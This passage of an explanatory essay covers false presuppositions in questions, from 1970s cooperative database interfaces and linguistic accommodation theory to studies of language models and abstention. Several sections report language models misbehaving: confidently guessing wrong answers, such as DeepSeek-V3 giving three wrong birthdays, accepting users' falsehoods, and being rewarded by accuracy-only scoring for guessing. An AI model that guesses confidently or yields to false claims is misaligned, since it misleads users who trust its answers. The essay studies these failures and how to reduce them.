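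The session shows that the method works on records collected for another purpose, but not that it helped real users, since Kaplan wrote the user's part himself.

### The closed-world assumption

CO-OP's search can show that the database has no record of a Linguistics course. Concluding that there are no such courses also requires assuming that the records are complete. The *closed-world assumption*, a rule associated with the computer scientist Raymond Reiter, supplies this premise by treating whatever the database does not record as false. Gaasterland and colleagues describe a closely related rule called *negation as failure*, under which "Chris is not enrolled" counts as true if the system cannot prove that Chris is enrolled.

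The closed-world assumption lets CO-OP refute a presumption with one empty search. If the database lists two prizes for Curie, for example, the assumption implies that she won no others. Without the assumption, a database could refute a presumption only if somebody had recorded the relevant negative fact, and people don't record every course that a university doesn't give. In the procedure from the logic of questions, a respondent whose information settles neither a presupposition nor its denial has to find out more before replying. Under the closed-world assumption, that case does not arise for facts of the kind the database records, because each one is either in the records or false.

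Whether the closed-world assumption is reasonable depends on who keeps the records. A university decides which courses it gives, so a course missing from its own catalogue is very probably not on offer. The Nobel Prize organisation's list of laureates is complete for the same reason. But if an archive holds 40 letters that Curie wrote in 1903 (an invented figure), a closed-world database will answer question (c) with "40", although she may have written hundreds. The right answer is "I don't know", which a database that strictly follows the assumption can never give.

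In its session, CO-OP replied that it knew of nobody who sponsored research in computer science. This was true of NCAR's records, but it would have been absurd as a statement about the world, since the first page of Kaplan's paper acknowledges a grant from the National Science Foundation. The wording "I don't know of…" keeps the reply accurate, but a department head looking for money might still draw the wrong conclusion. Qwen similarly treated a lack of documents as evidence that an item didn't exist when it claimed, without the careful wording, that copper horse armour was not a recognised *Minecraft* item. The assumption that anything missing from the records doesn't exist is hard to justify for the open-ended knowledge a chatbot draws on.

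Even a well-kept database is missing some information. In *Turning Null Responses into Quality Responses*, a master's thesis from Simon Fraser University, Kao (1986) insists on distinguishing "no" from "null". If someone asks whether John Doe is a computing science student, "null" should mean that the system doesn't know. If someone asks who is taking a course, "null" should mean the same, and an empty set should mean that nobody is taking it.

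Kao cites a 1975 standards report that listed 14 things a blank entry could mean. One is that the entry doesn't apply to the person, as with the name of a bachelor's spouse. Another is that the value doesn't exist yet, as with a final grade before the exam. In the first case, "Who is his wife?" has a false presupposition, while in the second the user only has to wait. A later system by Eric Mays could use this distinction. If asked whether John had passed a course that was still running, it would say that the semester hadn't ended and offer to let the user know once he had passed.

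### False presumptions that CO-OP misses

CO-OP tests only the presumption that the set named by a question, or by a connected part of it, has at least one member, so it misses several kinds of mistake.

One kind of presumption depends on the meanings of words. A graph for "Did Sandy pass the prelims?" would contain Sandy, the prelims and the relation "pass". If the records include both Sandy and the exams, neither part is empty and CO-OP has nothing to correct. The question also presumes that Sandy *took* the prelims, but that follows from the meaning of "pass" and appears nowhere in the graph. So Kaplan's method seems unable to detect the presumption in his best illustration, unless somebody adds a rule linking passing an exam to taking it.

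Questioners can also be mistaken about number. The question about the contact at NASA Headquarters presumed that there was exactly one, and an empty-set test can't detect that there are several. Question (a) may be a similar case. If a database lists only prizes, winners and years, nothing in it is labeled "third". A system that ignored the word would find 1903 and 1911, treat (a) like (d), and return two correct dates to somebody who believes there was a third prize. The tolerance that helped the department head would hide the error in this case.

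Negative questions are difficult to handle because a false presumption can make their answers longer. Suppose a user asks which students did *not* fail CIS500 in spring 1977. If the university never gave the course, no student failed it, and a literal search would return every student on record. Because the result isn't empty, a system following CO-OP's rule would not check the presumption. "Did every student who took CIS500 pass?" has the same problem, since a statement about every member of an empty group is true on the usual logical reading.

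Kao adds that CO-OP can handle requests for data but not questions about how the database is organised, or questions that need substantial inference or comparison. Kao also suggests that the surface form of a question may not reveal every misconception, and argues for giving a system a separate body of knowledge about its data. Much of the work that followed CO-OP supplied such knowledge but lost some of the portability that Kaplan had wanted.

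### Questions that the database's structure rules out

In a typical university database, faculty teach courses and only students take them, so the query "Which faculty take courses?" can never return a result. CO-OP could report that it found no faculty who take courses, but the user might then reasonably try again next term.

In *Failures in Natural Language Systems*, Mays (1980) separates the two cases. An *extensional* failure comes from what the database currently contains, and an *intensional* failure comes from its structure, or *schema*, which defines what kinds of thing it can record and how they can be related. The contents may change every hour, but a schema often stays the same for months or years, so a user who learns that a failure is intensional will not waste time repeating the question.

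Mays's program checks whether the schema permits the relation in the question. If it doesn't, the program varies the relation, or either of the things it connects, to look for similar relations that do exist. For the example, it replies that it doesn't believe faculty can take courses, then adds that faculty teach courses and students take them. Mays thought that pointing out such a failure was usually not enough, because the user also needs to know what they can ask.

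The schema can also record that two groups never overlap. "Which teachers that advise students take courses?" asks about people who are both faculty, because they advise students, and students, because they take courses. If the schema records that no one belongs to both groups, no name can answer the question. The program therefore has to distinguish "men who are also faculty", a group that might be empty this year, from "men who are also women", which is empty by definition.

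Mays discusses further cases that would need richer information about the data:

- A user may ask for the average of grades that run from A to F. The system could say that it cannot average letters, though a designer might also convert them to numbers.
- A user may ask for the average social security number. The arithmetic is possible, but the result means nothing, and the system should explain what the numbers are for.
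- A user may ask for the position of the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk, which presumes that the database is up to date. A navy's records might be current for its own ships and hopelessly old for the enemy's.

In the last case, the database returns a position, but the questioner's presumption about the quality of the record is false. A test that checks only for empty results would miss this.

### Explaining why there is no answer

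Databases often contain *integrity constraints*, rules that their contents must always satisfy. Two examples are "No one is both a professor and a student" and "Everyone enrolled in a course is a student." Such rules are usually meant to keep out inconsistent data, but these two also imply that no professor can be enrolled in a course. When someone asks which professors are enrolled in CMSC 420, a system can detect that the question conflicts with the rules before it searches any records, and can cite them to explain why.

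Annie Gal and Jack Minker built a system at the University of Maryland on this idea, and its successors combined it with Kaplan's. As Gaasterland and colleagues describe the Maryland system, it first looks for a constraint that explains the failure. If it finds none, it looks for the smallest part of the query that fails, and then for the most general version of that part that still fails. They rank an explanation from constraints above a report of an empty set, for the same reason that Mays had: a query that conflicts with a constraint must fail, while other queries merely happen to. (They call the first kind of mistake a "misconception" and the second a "false presupposition", a looser use of that term than the logicians', since it includes many of Kaplan's presumptions.)

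An explanation can be too long. Several sets of constraints may account for the same failure, and explaining even one set fully can take many words. Gal's system used rules of thumb to choose among the sets and let users limit how much explanation they received, which is consistent with Grice's advice to say no more than the listener needs.

The later Maryland work also included ways to help the user after the correction. In *Cooperative Answers in Database Systems*, Gaasterland, Godfrey and colleagues describe CARMIN, a system that can *relax* a failed query by replacing a term with a more general one or by dropping a link between two conditions. For example, someone who finds no suitable flight from Washington's Dulles airport to New York's JFK might want to know about other ways to travel between the two areas. CARMIN can also store a traveller's restrictions, such as a refusal to pass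 through JFK, and leave out routes that break them.

Kathleen McCoy went further by trying to explain the questioner's mistake. Her example was "Where are the gills on a whale?" Logically, replying that whales have no gills is enough, but people who ask this probably think that whales are fish. McCoy's system compares the question with its general knowledge to work out where the mistake came from, and its reply adds that whales breathe through lungs. For question (a), this approach might produce "She won two; her daughter Irène Joliot-Curie shared the 1935 chemistry prize", on the theory that the person had counted a relative's prize.

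That theory could easily be wrong, since the person may have misread a date or heard the claim in an inaccurate quiz. Gaasterland and colleagues warn that when a system misjudges what a user wants, its answer can be less cooperative than if it had not tried to guess. Kaplan's bare correction is less helpful at its best, but it leaves less room for error because it covers only what is missing from the records.

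### The cost of finding the smallest failing part

A query with many conditions has many parts to test. "Which employees own red cars?" has four conditions: the person is an employee, the person owns the thing, the thing is a car, and the thing is red. Gaasterland and colleagues summarise work by Jürgen Janas, who pointed out that a query with *n* conditions has 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 2 smaller parts, excluding the whole query and the empty one. Four conditions give 14 parts, and twenty give more than a million.

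Like Kaplan, Janas ignored parts whose conditions have nothing to do with each other. "There is an employee, and there is a red car" can fail only if there are no employees or no red cars, and the system will test both of those anyway. This removes three of the 14 parts in the example. How much it helps depends on how the query's sets are connected. Ten sets in a chain, like the four in the question about Linguistics, have only 54 smaller connected parts, but there are 520 if nine of the sets all attach to the tenth. In the worst case, the work still grows exponentially.

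Looking for a single explanation avoids most of it. *How Not to Say "NIL"* (Janas, 1979) starts from the failed query and moves to smaller failing queries until no smaller one fails. A simple version goes through the conditions one at a time, removing each and running the query with the rest. If the result is still empty, the condition stays out. Otherwise, it is put back.

Suppose some employees own boats but none own cars, and other people do own cars. Without "red", the query still returns nothing, so "red" stays out. Without "car", it returns the boat owners, so "car" goes back. "Employee" and "own" also go back, because the query returns other people's cars without the first and pairs of employees and cars without the second. After four tests, one for each condition, the remaining query is "employees who own cars", and the system can report that no employee owns a car. The method works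 because adding conditions to a query that returns nothing can never make it return something.

Godfrey (1997), in *Minimization in Cooperative Response to Failing Database Queries*, studies the general problem of what to report when a query finds nothing. A *minimal failing subquery* is a part of the query that finds nothing, although every smaller part of it finds something. Godfrey considers this the best thing to report when the failure has no deeper cause, but notes that one query may have many of them. He also recommends finding a *maximal succeeding subquery*, which keeps as many of the conditions as possible and still returns a result, because it shows the user how to change the question.

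Even a small example can have many minimal failing subqueries. Suppose a buyer wants a flat with twenty features, grouped into ten pairs, and there are ten flats on the market. Each flat lacks both features of a different pair and has everything else, so no flat has all twenty. If the buyer asks for just one feature from each pair, there is still no match, but giving up any one of those ten features makes a flat available. Each such choice is therefore a minimal failing subquery, and there are 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, of them. Finding one takes twenty tests. Listing them all would take far longer and would be useless to the buyer, who would be helped much more by a maximal succeeding subquery, such as "There is a flat with everything except a balcony and a garage."

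So the work involved need not be a serious obstacle for a system that reports one mistake. Choosing which mistake to report is harder. In the CIS500 exchange the choice is obvious, because the course is missing. In the flats example, no single condition causes the problem, so calling any one of them the buyer's "mistaken belief" would be arbitrary.

### Language models as database interfaces

Today a language model can translate a question into a query in SQL, the standard language for relational databases, and the database runs it. This approach is called *text-to-SQL*. Language models handle far more varied wording than CO-OP's parser could, but good translation does not prevent stonewalling. A perfect SQL version of "Which students got Fs in Linguistics courses?" would return an empty table from the invented records above. If the interface then reports only that no students got Fs in Linguistics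 courses, it makes the same omission as the systems of the 1970s.

Kaplan's remedy still applies, because an SQL query is also made of conditions that a program can remove and test. But when nothing matches a "how many" question, SQL returns a one-row table containing zero, so a program that checks presuppositions only when the table is empty would miss the CIS500 question about how many people passed.

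Questions that the schema rules out are more dangerous. One of Mays's examples is "What is the cost of all courses taught by teaching assistants?", put to a database that doesn't record what courses cost. If the model writes a query that names a "cost" column, the database returns an error, which shows that something is wrong. But the model might instead use an existing column, such as the number of credits. The query would then run normally and return plausible figures that answer a different question. As with the Kitty Hawk, checking for an empty result would not catch this. The system has to compare the question with the schema before it runs the query, as Mays's program did in 1980.

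## The case for answering anyway

Suppose someone asks an assistant, "How early should I leave to pick up my sister from the airport?" and the assistant has no record of a sister. Under the closed-world assumption, it would reply that it didn't know of one, which would be absurd. It should accept that the person has a sister and help them work out when to leave.

Ordinary conversation is full of presuppositions that are new to the hearer but true. People mention "my sister", "my old boss" or "the leak in the kitchen" without first saying that they exist, and a hearer who challenged each of them could hardly hold a conversation. On this view, respondents should let presuppositions pass unless they have a good reason to object.

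### Common ground

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker uses the term *common ground* for the information that the parties to a conversation jointly take for granted. It isn't enough for each of them to know the same thing. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics*, Betty emails Fred that she will be in town tomorrow, then sends Barney the same message. Both men know, but neither knows that the other does. If she writes to them jointly instead, her visit becomes common ground between them.

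Stalnaker's *Common Ground* (2002) starts with a simple version in which common ground is *common belief*, meaning that everyone believes the statement, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on. He then explains how a presupposition can become common ground, using an example in which Alice tells Bob that she can't come to a meeting because "I have to pick up my sister at the airport," and Bob didn't know she had a sister.

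1. Alice and Bob both know that a competent speaker would say this only if she took it to be common ground that she had a sister.
2. So once she has said it, they both recognise that Alice takes this to be common ground.
3. Bob assumes that Alice knows whether she has a sister, so he believes that she has one.
4. That makes it common ground, as Alice expected.

Alice doesn't have to pretend that Bob already knew she has a sister. That fact has to be common ground only after she has spoken, when Bob is deciding whether to accept what she said.

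David Lewis named this process "accommodation". His *Scorekeeping in a Language Game* (1979) compares conversation with baseball. A batter who walks to first base after three balls breaks the rules, which require four, and the score does not change to make his walk correct. But the "score" of a conversation, which includes what the parties presuppose, does tend to change to make what people say acceptable. Lewis's rule is that when someone says something that requires a missing presupposition, that presupposition comes into existence at once, other things being equal and "within certain limits".

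Some linguists object to theories of presupposition that rely too heavily on accommodation. Stalnaker quotes Gerald Gazdar's complaint that such a theory treats most ordinary conversation as something special. That may be a problem for the theory, but it supports answering anyway. If speakers rely on accommodation all the time, a respondent who refused to accommodate would disrupt most conversations.

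### Wrong descriptions that pick out the right thing

A false presupposition can be harmless. In *Reference and Definite Descriptions*, Donnellan (1966) imagines a guest at a party who sees a man holding a martini glass and asks, "Who is the man drinking a martini?" Even if the glass contains only water, the guest has asked about a particular man, and somebody can give his name.

Now suppose the chairman of the local Teetotalers Union hears that a man is drinking a martini at the union's annual party, and asks the same question. He has no particular person in mind. If no one there is drinking a martini, his question has no straightforward answer. Donnellan calls the guest's use of the description *referential* and the chairman's *attributive*.

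Stalnaker uses a similar case to refine his account. Alice tells Bob that the man drinking a martini is a philosopher, but Bob knows the man is drinking Perrier. Bob may let the mistake pass, because the drink only served to identify the man. They then both treat it as true that the man is drinking a martini, though Bob doesn't believe it. Stalnaker therefore bases common ground on *acceptance*, which means treating a statement as true for some purpose, whether or not one believes it.

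"When did Einstein win the Nobel Prize for relativity?" contains a small mistake of this kind. Einstein won one Nobel Prize, the 1921 physics prize, which he received a year late, and the citation singled out his work on the photoelectric effect. By the logicians' test, the question has no true direct answer, since any direct answer implies that he won for relativity. But the person could mean only one prize, and someone filling in a timeline needs only its date.

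The example supports giving the date more strongly than it supports leaving the mistake uncorrected. Kaplan warned that silence confirms a mistake, and "He won the 1921 prize, but for the photoelectric effect" avoids this with a few more words. The correction would be a distraction in a timeline, but a student writing about how physicists received relativity would badly need it.

Question (a), about the date of Curie's third Nobel Prize, usually has no similar fallback. An exception would be someone who had seen a photograph of Curie receiving a gift of radium at the White House in 1921 and mistaken the event for a prize ceremony. For that person, "1921" would be the date of the right event, but a respondent who sees only the typed question can't tell that they have it in mind. Donnellan suggests a way to handle such doubts. Someone who is told to fetch "the book on the table", and finds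 no book on it but one beside it, can bring that one and ask whether it is the book the speaker meant.

### Stories, suppositions and exercises

"Why did Sherlock Holmes let Watson believe he was dead?" presupposes events that never happened. The right reply is that Holmes was hiding from Moriarty's surviving associates. It would be silly to object that Holmes never existed, because the presupposition only needs to be true within the story. A respondent may still have to correct a mistake about the story, as with "How did Watson kill Moriarty?"

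People can accept something, in Stalnaker's sense, without believing it, as they do when they plan for an emergency, presume that a defendant is innocent, or grant a point for the sake of argument. A question can rest on the same kind of acceptance. If somebody asks how old Curie would have been if she had won a third Nobel Prize in December 1921, the answer is 54, and a reply that she won only two would miss the point. Likewise, a pupil working out when two trains will meet doesn't need to be told that the trains are imaginary.

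Checking facts can even produce a wrong answer. Suppose a user says, "I believe that Curie won three Nobel Prizes", and asks whether they believe it. The correct answer is yes, whether or not the claim is true. Suzgun and colleagues found in 2025 that the truth of a claim affected how even capable language models responded when they had to acknowledge a user's belief in it. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) follows up on this work and finds that fact-checking can interfere with confirming what the user believes.

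Larson makes a similar complaint in *Premises, Problems, and the Conversational Blind Spot of Language Models*, arguing that models often keep questioning a premise after the conversation has moved on to its consequences. A person who wants to know what follows from a diagnosis doesn't want to hear repeatedly that the diagnosis might be wrong.

### What accommodation does not license

None of this shows that a respondent should accept something they know to be false. In Lewis's account, a presupposition comes into existence only if nobody objects, and one of his examples of an objection is "But France has three kings!"

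von Fintel (2006), in *What is Presupposition Accommodation, Again?*, describes two circumstances in which hearers accommodate new information. In the first, they have no view on whether the presupposition is true, and they trust the speaker to know. In the second, they don't want to challenge it, because it is irrelevant to their concerns and they would rather keep the conversation running smoothly. If everyone involved takes the presupposition to be false, he thinks accommodation is unlikely.

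Question (a) doesn't meet the first condition when the respondent knows how many prizes Curie won. It usually doesn't meet the second either, because someone who cares when a prize was awarded almost certainly cares whether it was awarded.

The sister example also works because Alice is the authority on her own family. People usually ask an assistant factual questions because they expect it to know more than they do. It therefore seems sensible to trust users about their sisters and kitchens but not about the history of physics. The copper horse armour in *Minecraft* falls in between. The player's question gives a model some reason to accept that the item exists, and the model can still say that it doesn't know how many armour points the item provides.

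Trusting the speaker isn't always enough to make a listener accept a presupposition. In an example of von Fintel's that Stalnaker discusses, a daughter tells her father that she and her fiancé are about to move to Seattle, and this is the first he has heard of an engagement. She certainly knows whether she is engaged, but the news is too important to present as background. Benbaji-Elhadad and Doron, in *How is presupposition accommodation constrained, again?*, note that controversial or surprising information is hard to accommodate.

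Some experimental evidence supports a limit of this kind. *Accommodating Presuppositions Is Inappropriate in Implausible Contexts* describes two experiments in which people read at their own pace and judged as they went whether the text had stopped making sense. The experiments used the triggers "the" and "too", and the results indicate that accommodation is inappropriate when the context makes the presupposed information implausible.

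Accommodation also changes only what people take for granted. Von Fintel quotes the philosopher Richmond Thomason's remark that acting as if we don't have a flat tyre won't repair it. If a respondent accepts that Curie won a third prize, the conversation can continue, but any date the two parties agree on will be wrong.

Stalnaker's advice is less permissive than the case for answering anyway might suggest. When Alice asks Bob, who is holding his baby daughter, "How old is he?", Stalnaker thinks the most straightforward response is to correct her. Bob can say "It's a girl", or "She is ten months old", which answers the question and lets Alice work out her mistake. An assistant asked about Einstein's prize can do the same by saying "Einstein won the 1921 prize for the photoelectric effect".

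### The "Hey, wait a minute" test

Hearers who object to a presupposition usually have to interrupt. In a Stanford course handout, the linguist Potts gives the example "Sam quit smoking." Hearers who reply "No, he didn't" still take for granted that Sam used to smoke. To question that, they have to say something like "Hey, wait a minute: I didn't know that Sam smoked!"

Linguists use the reply "Hey, wait a minute" to test for presuppositions. If somebody says, "Curie won her third Nobel Prize in 1921", it is natural to reply, "Hey, wait a minute, I didn't know she'd won a third." It would be odd to reply, "Hey, wait a minute, I didn't know it was in 1921", because the year is the speaker's main point and the hearer can dispute it directly. The handout credits Benny Shanon's 1976 work and also cites later work by von Fintel.

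The test isn't perfect. It also picks out side remarks, such as the one in "Curie, who grew up in Warsaw, won two Nobel Prizes", which many linguists do not count as presuppositions. And it identifies what a speaker has put in the background but not whether a hearer should accept it, because a hearer can object "I didn't know that" to true information as well as false.

### The Moses illusion

People often fail to challenge false presuppositions about things they know well. The standard example is the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Many people answer "two", although they know it was Noah. Erickson and Mattson published three experiments on this *Moses illusion* in 1981, and Buttner (2002) summarises them in a table of later research.

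In the first experiment, people read questions for five seconds each. On average, they fell for the distorted questions 52.3% of the time. The experimenters also checked whether participants knew the correct facts, so ignorance is not a good explanation. However, the experiment used only four distorted questions, so the exact figure is uncertain.

The illusion may occur because the question directs attention to the number of animals and away from the name. To test this, the second experiment turned the questions into statements for people to judge true or false. The illusion rate was 26.5%, and Erickson and Mattson concluded that focus was not the main cause. Focus may still contribute, since the rate was much lower than in the first experiment. But the second experiment also used printed booklets instead of a computer, which could have affected the rate. In the third experiment, which used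 questions in booklets, the rate for the basic version was 35.8%.

The illusion depends heavily on how similar the wrong name is to the right one. Moses and Noah are both Old Testament figures who received commands from God involving water. When "Nixon" replaces "Moses", the illusion disappears. According to *The Moses illusion*, the best-supported explanation is that people check a question in two stages. They first notice a possible mismatch, and only then inspect the question carefully. "Moses" fits the story well enough that they don't notice a mismatch.

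Carnegie Mellon University's page on Lynne Reder's research attributes the Moses illusion to a failure to notice the wrong name. The experiments therefore don't support the idea that people who know the right name think they should answer anyway. If people noticed the mistake and decided to overlook it, "two" could fairly be defended as a cooperative answer, because the Ark identifies the story. The experiments also suggest a risk in Einstein's case, since relativity is so closely associated with him that a respondent could easily miss the error.

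Presuppositions may be especially easy to miss. *Recalling presupposed information* (Masia et al., 2023) argues that they attract little attention or analysis because speakers present them as already given.

### How language models treat background content

Language models also tend to respond to the main point of what somebody says. *Hey, wait a minute* (Kim and Misra, 2025) tested ten models of up to 8 billion parameters on 300 English sentences such as "The librarian, who likes pasta, is famous!" The main point is that the librarian is famous, and the pasta is a side remark.

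The researchers first split each sentence into two, such as "The librarian likes pasta" and "The librarian is famous", and had the model generate replies to each. Then they restored the original sentence and measured how likely the model was to give each reply to it. With ten replies to each half, there were 100 comparisons per sentence. This method doesn't rely on replies the researchers wrote.

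A model might favour the second half of a sentence just because it is more recent. Kim and Misra therefore compared the results with those for sentences such as "The librarian likes pasta and is famous", in which both halves are part of the main point. The preference for the second half was about 14 percentage points stronger when the first half was a side remark. That difference was about 11 points larger in models trained to follow instructions than in base models, which lack this training.

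In a second experiment, the replies began with either "No, that's not true!" or "Hey, wait a minute!" "Hey, wait a minute!" weakened the models' preference for the main point, but only in sentences with a side remark. Even with that opening, models still tended to favour the main point. *No, they did not* (2022) describes an experiment in which people who had to choose among replies beginning with "No" picked one about the main point 73.9% of the time.

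Question (a) is mainly about the date, so a model with this preference would tend to talk about the date and leave the third prize alone. However, Kim and Misra used side remarks, not presuppositions of questions, and their sentences contained no known falsehoods. Their results concern what models prefer to talk about, not what they accept as true. In *Accommodation and Epistemic Vigilance*, Cheng, Hawkins and Jurafsky (2026) make a more direct connection by using accommodation to explain why models fail to challenge harmful beliefs.

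Whether models accept a false belief also depends on how the user words it. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026) replaced 3,462 facts with falsehoods such as "The capital of France is London" and worded each falsehood in 19 ways, producing 65,778 test items. They tested 18 models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, and excluded two that recalled too few of the facts.

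They tested each remaining model only on facts it got right without the false statement. They then gave it the statement and asked two yes-or-no questions, one about London and one about Paris. A model counted as accepting the falsehood only if it answered yes about London and no about Paris.

Averaged across the 16 models, some wordings were significantly more persuasive than chance would predict, and others significantly less:

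| More persuasive | Less persuasive |
|---|---|
| Commands ("Remember that…") | Questions ("Isn't London…?") |
| Appeals to authority | Reports of someone's belief ("My brother believes…") |
| Suppositions ("Suppose…") | Expressions of uncertainty ("might be") |
| Formal language | Counterfactuals ("If Berlin weren't…") |
| Emotional appeals | |
| Language for children | |

Neither column includes presuppositions, so this experiment does not clearly show that models are more easily persuaded by a falsehood when the user takes it for granted. Larger Llama and Gemma models accepted fewer falsehoods than smaller ones, but the instruction-trained Qwen models showed no such decline overall. Instruction training also generally reduced acceptance, but increased it by 18.1 percentage points in Qwen3-8B.

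Accepting a false claim isn't always a fault. If a user says, "Suppose London is the capital of France", and asks whether London is the capital, "yes" is a reasonable answer within the supposition. Du and colleagues' measure doesn't distinguish a model that accepts a claim in this way from one that is misled. Their questions also ask about the false claim directly, whereas a model that gets question (a) has to raise the issue of the third prize unprompted.

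## The case for declining when an answer is likely to be wrong

A respondent has to notice a false presupposition to correct it, but can decline to answer without noticing it. In *selective prediction*, a system estimates the probability that its best answer is right, and declines unless this estimate, called its confidence, is above a threshold. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) traces the idea to C. K. Chow, who in 1970 worked out the best rule for rejecting uncertain cases.

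*Coverage* is the share of questions such a system answers, and *risk* is the share of those answers that are wrong. Suppose a system would get 60 out of 100 questions right if it answered them all. If it answers only the 50 it is most confident about and gets 45 right, its coverage falls from 100% to 50% and its risk from 40% to 10%, but it leaves unanswered 15 questions it would have got right. Lowering the confidence threshold for answering increases coverage but, as *Post-Abstention* (2023) notes, it usually increases risk too.

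### Setting the threshold

The best threshold depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *k* points. If the probability of being right is *p*, the expected score for answering is

*p* − *k*(1 − *p*) = *p*(1 + *k*) − *k*

If a correct answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses *k* points and declining scores zero, the system should answer when its probability of being right, *p*, is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). With a penalty of 1, it should answer when it is more than 50% confident. A penalty of 3 raises the threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%. One prompt given to models in *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) sets a 100-point penalty for a wrong answer to a maths problem, which raises the threshold to about 99%. With no penalty the threshold is zero, so any guess with a chance of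 being right is better than declining.

### Why it should work for false presuppositions

Every direct answer to question (a), about the date of Curie's third Nobel Prize, entails that she won a third. A statement can't be more probable than something it entails, so no date can be more probable than the third prize itself. If a system gives the third prize a 10% chance and, supposing she won it, gives 1921 a 60% chance, its confidence in "1921" should be 10% × 60%, or 6%. With that confidence, it will decline at any of the thresholds given above except zero.

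This is a strong argument because the system needs no theory of questions. It doesn't have to recognise triggers, work out what all the direct answers have in common or assume that its records are complete. The method covers Wiśniewski's odd case in which all of a question's presuppositions are true but none of its direct answers is true. It also gives the right result for a model that has no information about copper horse armour.

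The argument depends on good confidence estimates. A system is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that, for example, about 80% of its answers with 80% confidence are correct. Its confidence also has to be lower for wrong answers than for right ones. A system that is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but with a threshold of 50% it would still give a date for the third prize. An ideal system would give every false answer a confidence near zero, so it would always decline (a).

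### Getting a confidence from a language model

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing a probability for each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability that the model would write that exact wording. But the same answer can be worded in many ways, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", and its probability is divided among them.

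Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* by labelling possible answers with letters and reading the model's probability for each letter. Their largest models were well calibrated in this format. Training a model further to be a helpful and harmless assistant appeared to ruin its calibration, but a single adjustment to the probabilities largely restored it.

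Lettered options don't suit question (a), however, because their probabilities add up to about 1. If every option is a date, the model can't give them all a probability near zero. An extra option, "none of the above", would solve this if models used it properly, but Kadavath and colleagues found that even their largest model was biased against it. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) tested eleven models on multiple-choice questions with the right option deleted. The instructions allowed them to answer "none", but they still chose a false answer between 12% and 97.5% of the time, depending on the model.

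Another approach is to ask the model the same question several times and check whether its answers agree. *Semantic entropy*, which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, groups answers by meaning, so different wordings of the same answer count as agreement. If *p<sub>i</sub>* is the share of answers in group *i*, a simple version of the measure is −Σ *p<sub>i</sub>* log<sub>2</sub> *p<sub>i</sub>*. Ten answers that all agree score 0, and ten answers with different meanings score about 3.3. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* explains the reasoning behind such measures, which is that incompatible answers to the same factual question indicate that the model has no stable belief about it.

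Consistent answers can still be wrong, though. A model that gives the same false date every time scores 0. If it answers question (d), about when Curie won "the" Nobel Prize, with "1903" five times and "1911" five times, it scores 1, although both dates are correct. The score also isn't a probability, so the threshold formula can't be applied until someone has checked how often answers with a given score are right.

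Kadavath and colleagues introduced two measures that use the model's own judgement:

- **P(True)** is the probability that a particular answer is right. The model first proposes an answer, then sees it again with the options "(A) True" and "(B) False". The probability of "(A)" is the confidence.
- **P(IK)**, short for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly. It doesn't depend on any proposed answer.

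P(True) was poorly calibrated when the model had no examples, and typically stayed near 50%. Calibration was much better with worked examples. For short answers, it also helped to show the model several of its own attempts before asking whether one of them was correct.

To train P(IK), the researchers had the model answer each question 30 times. If 20 answers were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know", so the target was the share of answers that were right. If only dates counted as answers to (a), that share would be zero, and so would an ideal P(IK).

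The real P(IK) was less reliable. One standard measure is the chance that a question the model can answer gets a higher score than one it can't, where 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing. A version trained on trivia scored 0.864 on new trivia questions but only 0.606 on a story-completion task. P(IK) did change sensibly with new information. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, it rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included a relevant Wikipedia article.

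The researchers also compared two models trained on different data to test whether P(IK) measured what a particular model knew or just how hard a question was. One model had an average P(IK) of 46.3% on questions that only it got right, and 40.8% on questions that only the other got right. P(IK) was higher on the questions the model could answer, but the difference was small, so it may largely reflect general difficulty. This could be a problem for (a), which looks like an easy question about a famous scientist.

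Later researchers have trained models to decline questions beyond their knowledge and to state their confidence in words. Without such training, models tend to overstate their confidence. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, adjusted P(True) using questions with known answers, then applied the threshold outside the model. This guarantees that raising the threshold never leads to more questions being answered. But when Moon adjusted P(True) on one set of trivia questions and tested the method on another, it did worse at a 75% threshold than telling models to give an answer or say "I abstain".

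### Scoring that rewards guessing

Even a model that estimates its own confidence well may have little reason to decline. In an exam where a wrong answer loses no more marks than a blank, students who are unsure do best to guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that most tests of language models work the same way. In one example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew it. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all of them wrong. On a test that gives no credit for "I don't know", even a random guess would score better on average, because it has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

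They imagine two models that are alike except that one admits when it is unsure and the other always guesses. The one that guesses gets higher accuracy, so developers who select models by accuracy will prefer it. Their later paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), gives a real example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last row below is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, which is the score with a penalty of 1:

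| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Right minus wrong | −4.8 | −56.2 |

By accuracy alone, o4-mini is the better model, although it gave a wrong answer to more than three-quarters of the questions.

The same paper shows how scoring by accuracy alone can discourage an improvement. Four leading models answered each SimpleQA question twice and gave a final answer only if they judged their two attempts consistent. With GPT-5, this reduced wrong answers from about 44% to 14% of questions, but also reduced right answers from 49% to 42%. A company that cared only about accuracy would reject the change, but with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the change raises the score from 0.05 to 0.28.

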